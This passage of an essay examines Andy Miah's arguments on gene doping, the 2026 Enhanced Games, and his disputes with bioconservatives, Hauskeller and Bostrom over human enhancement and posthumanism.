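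His book *Genetically Modified Athletes* followed in 2004. According to the publisher's summary, Miah argues that being human matters in sport and that genetic modification need not threaten this, but he does not hold that "anything goes". Cutter (2005), reviewing the book, reports that Miah accused policy makers of worrying too much about drugs and too little about other technologies with similar effects, and that he raised the possibility of separate competitions for genetically enhanced athletes. In his Times Higher Education review, *Uphill race for GM sprinters?* (2005), the law lecturer Guy Osborn describes a stranger proposal, a handicapping system in which the slope of the playing field would depend on how much artificial help an athlete had received. Officials could run such a system only if they knew who had been modified, and Miah doubted that they could always find out. A perfect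 handicap would also cancel the advantage that made athletes want the modification.

Fukuyama's endorsement of *Genetically Modified Athletes* is worded identically on Miah's web page about the book (2006) and in the bookseller Bokus's listing. Routledge's own page for the book (2004) includes other reviews but not Fukuyama's. Both copies of the endorsement come from promotional material.

In *Why I...believe genetic modification could be good for sport and society*, Miah (2004) argued that gene doping might make sport fairer. He called the genetic differences between athletes "an irrelevant inequality" and suggested using the technology to remove them, or letting every athlete use it as they wished. Yet in *Chilling new world*, Miah (2006) says that sport has always been based on genetic difference. The two claims lead to different policies. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, who won seven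 Olympic medals in the 1960s, had inherited a mutation that gave him far more red blood cells than most of his rivals. His rivals should perhaps have been free to copy the mutation if genetic differences are irrelevant to sport. But if sport is built on such differences, his advantage was a proper part of the contest, and whether anyone else may acquire it remains an open question.

In *Is "gene doping" wrong?* (2005), Miah posed a harder case for the authorities, asking them to imagine that the child of a genetically modified person wanted to become an elite athlete. If the child had inherited the modification, she would not have chosen it or broken any rule, and her genes would be as much her own as Mäntyranta's were his. Excluding her would seem unfair, but if officials let her compete, they would need to explain why an adult who chose the same gene could not. This problem arises only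 with heritable changes, since a gene added to an adult's muscles would not pass to the child.

In the 2005 essay, Miah also argues that rules on gene transfer in sport must be "subservient" to society's wider bioethical and legal judgments. He had been blunter a year earlier, writing that once medicine uses genetic modification legally, it would be unreasonable for sport to prohibit it. But legality in medicine doesn't by itself make a sporting ban unreasonable. The law allows adults to ride motorcycles, yet marathon organizers may still disqualify a runner who uses one. Legal medical use would weaken the claim that gene transfer is too dangerous for athletes, but a sport can have other reasons for its rules.

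Miah's more practical proposals concern who makes those rules. In the memorandum he asked for scrutiny from outside sport, for instance by Britain's Human Genetics Commission, and for a permanent inquiry into the ethics of performance that would cover equipment as well as drugs. He also wanted to protect team doctors' judgment from commercial and competitive pressure. *Current anti-doping policy* (Kayser, Mauron and Miah, 2007) argued that the ethical basis of testing rested on unsubstantiated assumptions about fairness and dubious claims about protecting athletes' health. It argued for allowing enhancement under medical supervision instead.

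The abstract of *Rethinking enhancement in sport* (2006) makes the more positive claim that altitude chambers and gene transfer can "enrich the practice of elite sports". Miah discusses both the liberty of adults to modify their bodies and the risks to children and coerced athletes at the end of the paper. He had written about children the year before in "Doping and the child", a commentary for *The Lancet*. But he is clearer about who needs protection than about how a sport would provide it. A supervising doctor can check an athlete's heart and blood, but can do little for someone who takes a drug only because all her rivals do.

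By 2019 Miah was presenting gene doping as part of a larger project. The title of his chapter in a handbook of sports genetics described it as a "transhuman case" for gene doping, and he announced the chapter in a note headed *Gene Doping for Humanity*.

### What a race is for

Miah accepts that the means matter in sport. He wrote in 2011 that if a mountaineer reaches the summit by helicopter, we might deny that she has climbed the mountain. But if a scientist needed coffee to make a discovery, people care about the discovery, not the coffee. Miah also conceded that a prosthetic leg that lets its wearer outrun everybody else, though no problem for someone who wants it for daily life, raises a problem of fairness for an athlete, partly because the competitors have already agreed on how they will take part.

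Athletes can change their rules by agreement, so the prosthetic leg shows only that they should follow the rules they have. The helicopter is a more serious limit, because flying up a mountain would not be climbing it even if mountaineers agreed to allow it. A genetically modified runner still has to run, so gene doping differs from the helicopter. Miah (2010) made this point in *Gene Doping*, in answer to an essay in *Science* by three colleagues, two of them scientists who worked with WADA. He wrote that modified athletes would "still train, struggle and achieve", and that the only change would be that their genetic advantages came from choice instead of the "genetic lottery". A critic therefore has to show that a race is about more than who runs fastest on their own legs.

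Sandel's answer in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) is that sport honors natural gifts and what athletes make of them. He thinks a good running shoe helps reveal a runner's gift, but a drug that accounts for much of the performance obscures it, and spectators end up admiring the pharmacist instead of the athlete. Murray similarly argues in *Good Sport* (2018) that the value of sport lies in natural talents and the virtues athletes show in perfecting them. He had argued since the 1980s that drugs also put pressure on athletes who would rather not take them, so a ban protects their freedom as well as restricting it.

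The Norwegian philosopher Sigmund Loland proposes a more exact test. He thinks sport should reduce inequalities that athletes cannot influence, as boxing does with weight classes, and should reward what they develop through their own efforts. Training works because the body adapts to exertion. A drug or an added gene bypasses some of that process and shifts part of the responsibility for the result from the athlete to experts. By this test, sleeping in an altitude chamber looks doubtful too. A critic who accepts this implication can answer Miah's charge of inconsistency by calling for a stricter rule.

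Miah's reply about the genetic lottery works against anyone who says that athletes deserve their natural talents. It does not work against Sandel, who agrees that nobody earns a gift and values it partly for that reason. Gene doping would not remove luck from sport either, because athletes from rich countries would probably get better doctors. In *genetics bioethics sport* (2007), Miah also argues that WADA relies on "a contested assumption" that sport has a single code of ethics. This is a fair objection to a global ban, but it also applies to his own claim that elite sport is essentially about exceeding limits, which many athletes and spectators would reject.

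Mike McNamee, a British philosopher of sport and medicine, objects to Miah's strategy of promoting transhumanism through sport. In "Whose Prometheus?" (2007), he complains that people rarely ask whether enhancement is a proper goal of sports medicine, which he says lets transhumanists use elite sport to make their ideology respectable. On this view, a doctor who repairs a runner's tendon is not committed to making the runner faster. McNamee describes the strategy accurately, since Miah had written in 2003 that sport was "a unique environment where transhumanism can gain social credibility".

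McNamee is also the critic most clearly linked to Miah's work. Miah's selective list of works that cite or review *Genetically Modified Athletes* includes McNamee's *Sports, Virtues and Vices* (2008) but nothing by Sandel, Murray or Loland, whose arguments are about enhanced athletes in general.

### The Enhanced Games

On 24 May 2026, about forty swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters competed in Las Vegas at the first Enhanced Games, an event without the usual anti-doping rules. The Australian businessman Aron D'Souza had founded it three years earlier. *Enhanced Games* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, reports that athletes could take drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration under medical supervision. Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026) lists testosterone, growth hormone, peptides and stimulants among the permitted substances. Nobody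 had to take them. In Cycling Weekly's *'I'm on a mission to build a new superhumanity'*, D'Souza ruled out cocaine and said he didn't want athletes to cut off a limb and replace it with carbon fiber. He also said he opposed drugs that were "against the spirit of sport", which is WADA's phrase.

The company's chief executive, Max Martin, told Reason that performance enhancements are "not that dangerous" (*Max Martin on the Enhanced Games, Regulation, and Human Potential*, 2026). The company was also planning to offer enhancement to the public through a telehealth service. In the University of Birmingham's *The dangers of legitimising doping*, Ian Boardley, who has researched doping for more than fifteen years, called the claim that supervision makes doping safe "incorrect and misleading". UK Athletics (2026) refused to recognize the Enhanced Games as a legitimate competition.

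The philosopher Byron Hyde was less hostile. According to the University of Bristol's *BBC Features Byron Hyde in Enhanced Games Coverage*, he thinks governing bodies are inconsistent if they condemn the Games while accepting boxing, which can cause dementia. His argument has the same form as Miah's comparison of altitude chambers with blood doping, and it too could lead to stricter rules, in this case for boxing.

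The results were modest. *The Enhanced Games* (Popke, 2026) reports that in the last event of the day, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev beat the 50-meter freestyle world record of 20.88 seconds. It was the only world record broken. Three of the nine enhanced weightlifters failed to register a total, according to Weightlifting House's *Enhanced Games Interview*. The organizers said that twelve athletes had set personal bests.

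These results count a little against two of Miah's expectations. In 2003 he thought athletes would need drugs to keep surpassing their predecessors, but in Las Vegas they had the drugs and broke one record by a fraction of a second. In 2010 he expected "considerable interest" in the achievements of genetically modified athletes, but the article from Bangor University suggests that the Games weren't entertaining enough to excuse their risks. However, most of the world's best athletes stayed away, and World Aquatics had said it would ban people who took part. The permitted drugs were also familiar, so the event could not test gene doping.

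The Enhanced Games could not settle the question of safety either. The French researchers Thierry Ménissier, Fabien Ohl and Patrick Trabal report in The Conversation's *Enhanced Games* (2026) that an expert panel on doping could not judge the health effects because it did not know what the athletes had taken. They add that the Games permitted equipment that sport normally bans, which makes it harder to attribute a fast time to a drug.

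The same article says that D'Souza's position draws on arguments similar to Miah's. Miah praised the article in *Why did The Enhanced Games flop?*, but wrote that there was "so much that is bad" about the Games that they did not match his arguments or the world he imagines. He was especially suspicious of organizers who call everyone else in sport corrupt. Before the event, he had told DW that its appeal to bodily autonomy would be "a tough argument to make", because many of the athletes seemed to be choosing from a position of vulnerability. Some were short of money at the end of their careers, and others had accepted that they would never be champions in conventional sport.

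His point about vulnerability is consistent with his earlier concern for coerced athletes, but it applies to more than the Las Vegas event. Athletes in many sports have short careers and uncertain incomes, so financial pressure would affect their choices under almost any permissive system. Distrust of the organizers is a reason to want different ones. The Games had adult volunteers, open drug use and medical supervision, which are close to what Miah, Kayser and Mauron had recommended, so Miah still needs to say what would make a better event acceptable.

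Miah also told DW that the experiments on healthy people needed for a safer system were "highly unlikely to happen". Ten years earlier, in *Should blood doping be legal in sport*, he had said that sports organizations have a moral obligation to invest in the safest forms of enhancement. Without experiments on healthy people, they could not easily identify those forms. In his 2010 essay, he had expected society to accept gene transfer for health before sport did, so perhaps athletes could eventually rely on what medicine had learned. In 2003 he had proposed the reverse order, in which athletes would make enhancement acceptable to everyone else.

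## Miah's disputes with bioconservatives and transhumanists over human nature

Many people would probably stop objecting to enhancement if medicine or sport made it familiar. Bioconservatives would still object, because they think it could destroy something that people ought to keep. In *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama calls this "Factor X", meaning whatever remains of a person once we set aside talent, looks, class and skin color, and entitles everyone to the same basic respect. He thinks it consists of reason, language and emotion together in a whole human being, rather than any one of them, and he fears that engineers would damage the whole by improving a part. For example, he wrote in a 2004 magazine essay that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

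Fukuyama also has a political fear, that the belief in a shared nature, on which he bases equal rights, might not last if some families could buy children who were plainly more capable than others. In *cDNA*, a short chapter on cyborgs, Miah (2022) calls Factor X "indescribable" and presents this as a fear of an endless, superhuman life without suffering. This understates Fukuyama's argument. He does describe Factor X, if loosely, and his worry about equality applies to enhancements far short of immortality.

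Kass appeals to feeling in his 1997 essay "The Wisdom of Repugnance," which was about human cloning but became a standard reference in arguments over enhancement too. He concedes that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. But he thinks people can sense through disgust that something is wrong before anyone can explain why, as with incest between a father and a consenting adult daughter.

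Other critics worry that a drug replaces the authentic self. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient, Tess, who became confident and sociable on the antidepressant. When she came off it, she told Kramer that she was not herself. Tess thought the drug had given her her own personality, though a critic would say it had given her someone else's.

Dezeen's *We need to think of our bodies as works in progress* reports a talk in which Miah addressed this fear of a "loss of self". He replied that the body is a work in progress that can benefit from technology. He also pointed out that pacemakers had become accepted, and predicted that people would eventually drop their concerns about "biological transgressions". The idea of a work in progress fits Tess's case, since she judged the change for herself and approved of it. It is less helpful when a worker takes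 a drug because an employer prefers cheerful staff, since the employer is then directing the change. Miah may well be right that repugnance will fade, but Kass already allows for that, and people can get used to bad things as well as good ones.

In the 2013 talk, Miah responds to the argument from dignity by mentioning a rival account of moral status, on which status belongs to persons, meaning beings with certain mental capacities, whatever their species. He reports the view without arguing for it. If it is correct, people would lose no standing by ceasing to be typically human, and some animals might deserve more standing than they now get. But mental capacities come in degrees, so a being with much greater ones might claim greater rights. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan has answered that personhood is a threshold, and that everyone who reaches it has the same status. This secures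 equality in theory, but no definition of a person can guarantee that people would go on believing in it, which is Fukuyama's concern.

Miah also denies that there is a finished human nature to protect. He calls the species, like the body, a work in progress, and says that people have always pushed back the limits of biology. Bostrom's essay *A history of transhumanist thought* (2005) opens with the similar claim that the desire for new capacities is as old as humanity. Both are right about the past, but Fukuyama can accept their claims and still hold that human nature exists. He defines it as what is typical of the species for genetic reasons, and the range of typical traits can shift over time without disappearing.

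The speed of the drift matters more. The ability to digest milk in adulthood spread among herding peoples over thousands of years. Nobody chose it, and it did not suddenly divide neighbors into different kinds of beings. Parents who could buy genetic changes might create such a divide in a generation or two. Deliberate change does have an advantage over evolution, because people can aim at human welfare and notice mistakes. So the history shows that changing human biology isn't wrong in itself, but it offers no reassurance about rapid changes that only some people can afford. The pacemaker is a closer precedent because doctors introduced it deliberately and within a lifetime, though patients' children don't inherit it.

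In the same talk, Miah responds to the charge, associated with Sandel, that enhancement is a quest for perfection or control. He expects enhancement to give people more "opportunities to screw up our lives", and says he would rather have those opportunities than leave things to chance.

### Hauskeller's doubt about what makes a human better

Michael Hauskeller doubts that advocates of enhancement know what they mean by "better". A sharp knife is better than a blunt one because everybody knows what a knife is for. People have no agreed purpose, so a drug that improves someone's memory may not make them a better human being or give them a better life, even though it makes them better at remembering. It might, for example, only make them remember every humiliation more clearly.

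Miah (2013), in a review of Hauskeller's *Better Humans?*, reports that the book makes a case for one kind of enhancement after another, only to argue against each. According to the review, Hauskeller argues that an enhancement may improve one ability at the expense of others, that brain implants would leave people without a sense of self, and that defeating ageing would lead people to value life less. Like Sandel, he prefers gratitude for our biological gifts to constant efforts to improve on them. He also thinks we cannot improve on human beauty, because our standards depend so heavily on the human form. Miah answers this last point with the Japanese "bagel heads", who show that some people want to look strange but not that anyone has found a higher form of beauty.

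Miah calls Hauskeller's rejection of enhancement "compelling" but thinks the book neglects the benefits. His main complaint is that Hauskeller fails to see that enhancement has already begun, with coffee, fluoride and laser surgery. Hauskeller could accept this and become more worried, because one of his concerns, as Miah reports it, is that once people start enhancing themselves they may not know when to stop.

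In the 2013 talk, Miah says that critics like Hauskeller seem to require certainty that a choice will improve our lives. He admits he cannot guarantee that a runner with more fast-twitch muscle will have a better life overall. But he argues that nobody can guarantee that television, cars or telephones have made the world better either, and that someone who gets a tattoo may regret it at 60. He says most of what people do is a risk, so they use their judgment.

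This reply would be a good answer to someone who demanded certainty, but the critic Miah describes in his own review makes a more modest case, which depends on "the balance of probabilities". Asking whether a benefit is likely is ordinary prudence. The reply also doesn't address the doubt about the word "better", which matters because accepting uncertain odds requires knowing what counts as a good outcome.

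The reply also works better when a bad result can be undone. Suppose an enhancement has a 60 percent chance of making someone's life 10 points better and a 40 percent chance of making it 20 points worse. If the change is permanent, the average result is a loss of 2 points. If the person can undo a bad result and end up only 1 point worse off, the average is a gain of 5.6. On these invented figures, taking the risk is foolish unless a bad result can be undone. An adult may still choose the permanent change, but needs to know the odds, and Miah admits that buyers often don't. He recalls a bodybuilder who listed the supplements he had tried while a nutritional scientist dismissed them one after another as useless.

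Miah's examples of cars and telephones raise a different problem from the tattoo, which only the person who gets it may regret. People who never drove still breathed the exhaust, and many now live in towns where it is hard to manage without a car. If enhancement changed a whole society in this way, people who declined it would also bear some of the risk. An individual's right to take risks cannot justify imposing them on others, so the society would need some way to decide together.

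### Two letters about Utopia

Miah also has disagreements on his own side of the debate. In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) writes as a posthuman addressing a present-day human. The posthuman asks the reader to recall a moment of bliss, and the wish that life could always be like that, before routine dulled the feeling. It says that to make life stay good, people would have to defeat ageing and the other causes of death, expand their minds beyond any human genius, and change the brain so that well-being replaces suffering. The posthuman begs them to try, because it will exist only if they succeed.

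Miah (2007) answered Bostrom's letter with *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, which is addressed to "Dear Posthumanity" and signed "Your Previous Self". An academic journal published the reply as *Letter to Utopia* (Miah, 2008), in the same volume as Bostrom's letter. Bostrom has since revised his letter, and the 2020 version lacks some phrases that Miah quotes, such as "yellowing photos", so a few of Miah's complaints may fit the earlier text better.

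Miah distrusts the claim to greater intelligence made by Bostrom's posthuman. He tells it that people in his time have dealt with many who believed themselves superior, that racial science has not entirely disappeared, and that enhancement brings no "greater entitlements". The posthuman does not ask for any. It calls humans "the closest of kin" and claims to have a better life but not a higher moral rank. Yet it also compares human culture to a coral reef built by "humble polyps", so a reader may fairly wonder how it would treat humans. Miah shares Fukuyama's fear of what more capable beings might do to everyone else, but he asks them to behave as equals, whereas Fukuyama would prevent them from existing.

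Miah also finds the idea of the posthuman remote from present hardship. Bostrom uses commuter trains as an image of deadening routine, but Miah replies that in some countries a dull commute would be something to work towards. In *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, the philosopher Andrés Vaccari similarly argues against Bostrom that anyone who really wants to benefit humanity should begin with the people in most need and the food and medicine already available. He adds that anyone who finds posthumanity desirable but thinks other priorities more urgent is not a transhumanist. Miah may not be a transhumanist by that definition, since he too puts fundamental needs first.

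Miah distinguishes the suffering of a lifetime of kidney stones from the hard work of raising a child, and he would like to keep hardships of the second kind. He also says that he and his partner have grown through difficult times, and that he cannot easily separate their bliss from the difficulty. Bostrom partly accommodates this view. The posthuman in his letter warns that every emotion has a function and that people should prune carefully, and nothing in the letter rules out effort. A posthuman parent could get up five times a night for a baby without feeling wretched. Raising a child is therefore better evidence for the value of commitment than for the value of suffering. Miah's remark about his partner is stronger evidence for the value of suffering, because it suggests that their love would be different without their painful past.

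In the 2013 talk, Miah still doubted that a life without any suffering would be well lived, though he wanted to free people from suffering caused by disease. He also rejected "the goodness of our fragility", a view he credited to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, although the phrase is closer to the title of a 1995 article by the bioethicist Erik Parens. Nussbaum argues that some of the best things in life, including love, are valuable partly because people can lose them. Miah sounds closer to her view in the letter than in the talk.

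Miah suspects that Bostrom treats happiness as the highest goal. He says he has gained insight from moments of extreme banality, and that the posthuman seems reconciled with the world in a way "richer than happiness". Bostrom gives him some grounds for this suspicion by writing that one drop of Utopian joy would "justify and set right a human life". But Bostrom also describes mind as an end in itself. His posthuman adds that "happy" is only a human word, and that what it feels is as far beyond feelings as what it thinks is beyond thoughts.

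That defense has a drawback because, as Vaccari points out, an unknown cannot be a reason to do something. He could agree to try kite-surfing for the first time because he already understands why it might be fun, but he has no such understanding of a state beyond feelings. Bostrom answers that people need only remember the best of human life and move in that direction. Miah denies that there is a problem because he thinks he can imagine anything, and he cites the myth of Icarus as proof that people conceived of flight long before they could fly. But it is easier to picture a man with wings than to know what a new sense would be like. Someone deaf from birth can learn that music exists and that others love it, and still be unable to imagine hearing it.

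Miah and Bostrom agree about gradual change more than Miah implies. Miah expects many small steps instead of a single leap, and looks for ideas in nature, such as an animal's ability to see in the dark. Bostrom's posthuman says the transformation can be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. Miah is the less cautious of the two. Bostrom advises people to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until they have the wisdom to do it right. Miah asks how people would know they had it, and thinks it "doesn't seem too bad" to keep moving before the world is ready, provided they are mindful of the risks. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, presents moderate enhancement as a non-radical path to radical enhancement, so gradual change will do little to reassure a bioconservative who objects to the end result.

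In a postscript, Miah reports receiving another letter, apparently from the Utopians' successors. "It's all gone wrong!" they write, warning him that the senders of the letter from Utopia are trying to mislead him. He leaves open which letter to believe. The joke works well against Bostrom's choice to have a contented witness vouch for a future that nobody has seen, but it is less fair to what Bostrom wrote. Bostrom's posthuman narrator admits to having no blueprint, warns that fools will build fools' paradises, and fears that the pursuit of Utopia will bring out the worst in people. Miah also asks whether Utopia is an end state that its people merely maintain, but in the 2020 text Bostrom describes its society as a tapestry that nobody ever finishes.

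### Immortality and science fiction in bioethics

In a paper on resilience and radical enhancement, published in the same issue as the letters, Miah proposed that applied bioethics, which deals with practical decisions in medicine and research, should set aside the most radical enhancements and restrict its use of science fiction. He argued that living to 200 is very different from living forever, and that only lifespans of the first sort are probable enough to concern bioethicists. He would leave immortality, and the question of whether death gives life its meaning, to general philosophy, where he thought they had a crucial place.

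The proposal makes sense for a committee deciding whether to approve a trial of an anti-ageing drug. Its members need to know about side effects and pensions, but not whether people would be bored after living for ten thousand years. The rule also seems even-handed, since it excludes the most extreme claims of both transhumanists and their opponents. But it would have to allow warnings that do not depend on immortality. In a 2001 essay, for example, Kass asked what people would gain from even twenty more years, and whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing a quarter more games.

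The rule is harder to reconcile with Miah's letter, where he tells the posthuman that humanity will need "the imaginations of science fiction writers" as well as the progress of science. The two are compatible if novelists suggest what people might want and bioethicists judge what is likely to happen. But if bioethicists wait until a technology looks probable, companies may have already invested in it and patients may be waiting for it, which makes it harder to refuse. Miah saw the value of early discussion when he enlisted artists to imagine futures that nobody could yet study.

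By 2013 Miah was warning against the opposite mistake of deciding that posthumanism had no urgency, which he said would let the professions ignore "the long term implications of their work". That is a reason to discuss distant possibilities with doctors and engineers as well as philosophers. He could still leave immortality out of the discussion, because by then the posthuman future he was defending consisted largely of modest changes. He did write about immortality in 2020, for a handbook of posthumanism.

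### Posthumanism and the future Miah hopes for

Miah could set aside Bostrom's kind of future and still defend the posthuman because he also draws on cultural theory. According to *Posthumanism* (2011), writers such as N. Katherine Hayles, Neil Badmington and Elaine Graham produced the first systematic academic works on the subject around the turn of the century, while Fukuyama's book opened a wider political argument about biotechnology. Herbrechter (2026) explains in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* that "posthumanism" can mean talk about the posthuman or, with the stress on "post-", can turn attention to what follows humanism.

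Miah (2008), in *A Critical history of Posthumanism*, describes posthumanism both as a particular way of reading the history of philosophy and as an attempt to rethink what it means to be human as new technologies emerge. He finds no obvious beginning, middle or end to it, and compares its condition at the time to that of postmodernism in the early 1990s, including its potential to divide academic disciplines. An ethicist might ask whether a mood-altering drug is safe and whether patients take it freely, while a cultural theorist might ask where people got the idea of an authentic self that the drug could threaten. Miah wants the second inquiry to inform the first. In his review, he therefore complained that Hauskeller had cited Bostrom, Harris and Sandel but not Graham, Badmington or Donna Haraway, the theorist best known for writing about cyborgs.

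The introduction to *On Progress and Reason*, an article about transhumanism and posthumanism, cites Miah for the view that technology is undermining any stable notion of human nature. If that is true, bioconservatives cannot appeal to a fixed human essence, but it does not follow that enhancement is good. People can value something that changes, such as a language, and still object to particular changes someone proposes. A theorist who rejects a fixed human nature may be just as suspicious of companies that sell self-improvement.

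Miah's more recent writing about merging with machines has a similar gap. In the 2022 chapter, he argues that the cyborg whose machine parts were visibly distinct from the body belongs to the industrial era, and that today's cyborg owes more to gene editing and other ways of modifying biology from within. He notes that people apply the word to anyone from a cyclist or a mobile phone user to someone with a neural link, and suggests that it now works more like "carbon" or "DNA" than like a label for one kind of being. He concludes, "We are all cyborgs now and we love it." But if a cyclist is a cyborg, the fact that we are all cyborgs doesn't help us decide whether to accept a brain implant. Miah recognizes part of this problem, warning that the idea may lose its power to make people ask what kind of life is worth living.

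Miah's own answer to that question in 2013 was that the posthuman era might come from banks that store DNA for harvesting stem cells, from embryo selection, or from "certain civil rights", which he did not specify. He told his audience that it might not come from life extension or cosmetic surgery. He said a posthuman generation would worry less about the "yuck factor" of biotechnology and be more willing to donate organs and give blood. Miah called this "my kind of posthuman future" and said that people would lose no humanity in it and would become "more morally conscious agents".

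Much of this would appeal to people who reject enhancement. Giving blood makes nobody more than human, and a bioconservative can admire it as an act of solidarity. Repugnance can still discourage donation. Kass once described organ transplantation as "a noble form of cannibalism", and a person who feels that way may hesitate to sign a donor card. But Miah does not show that losing this feeling would make people more generous. Many people also find it repugnant to buy a kidney from someone poor, and a generation that no longer felt disgust at what medicine does with bodies might be readier both to donate organs and to trade in them.
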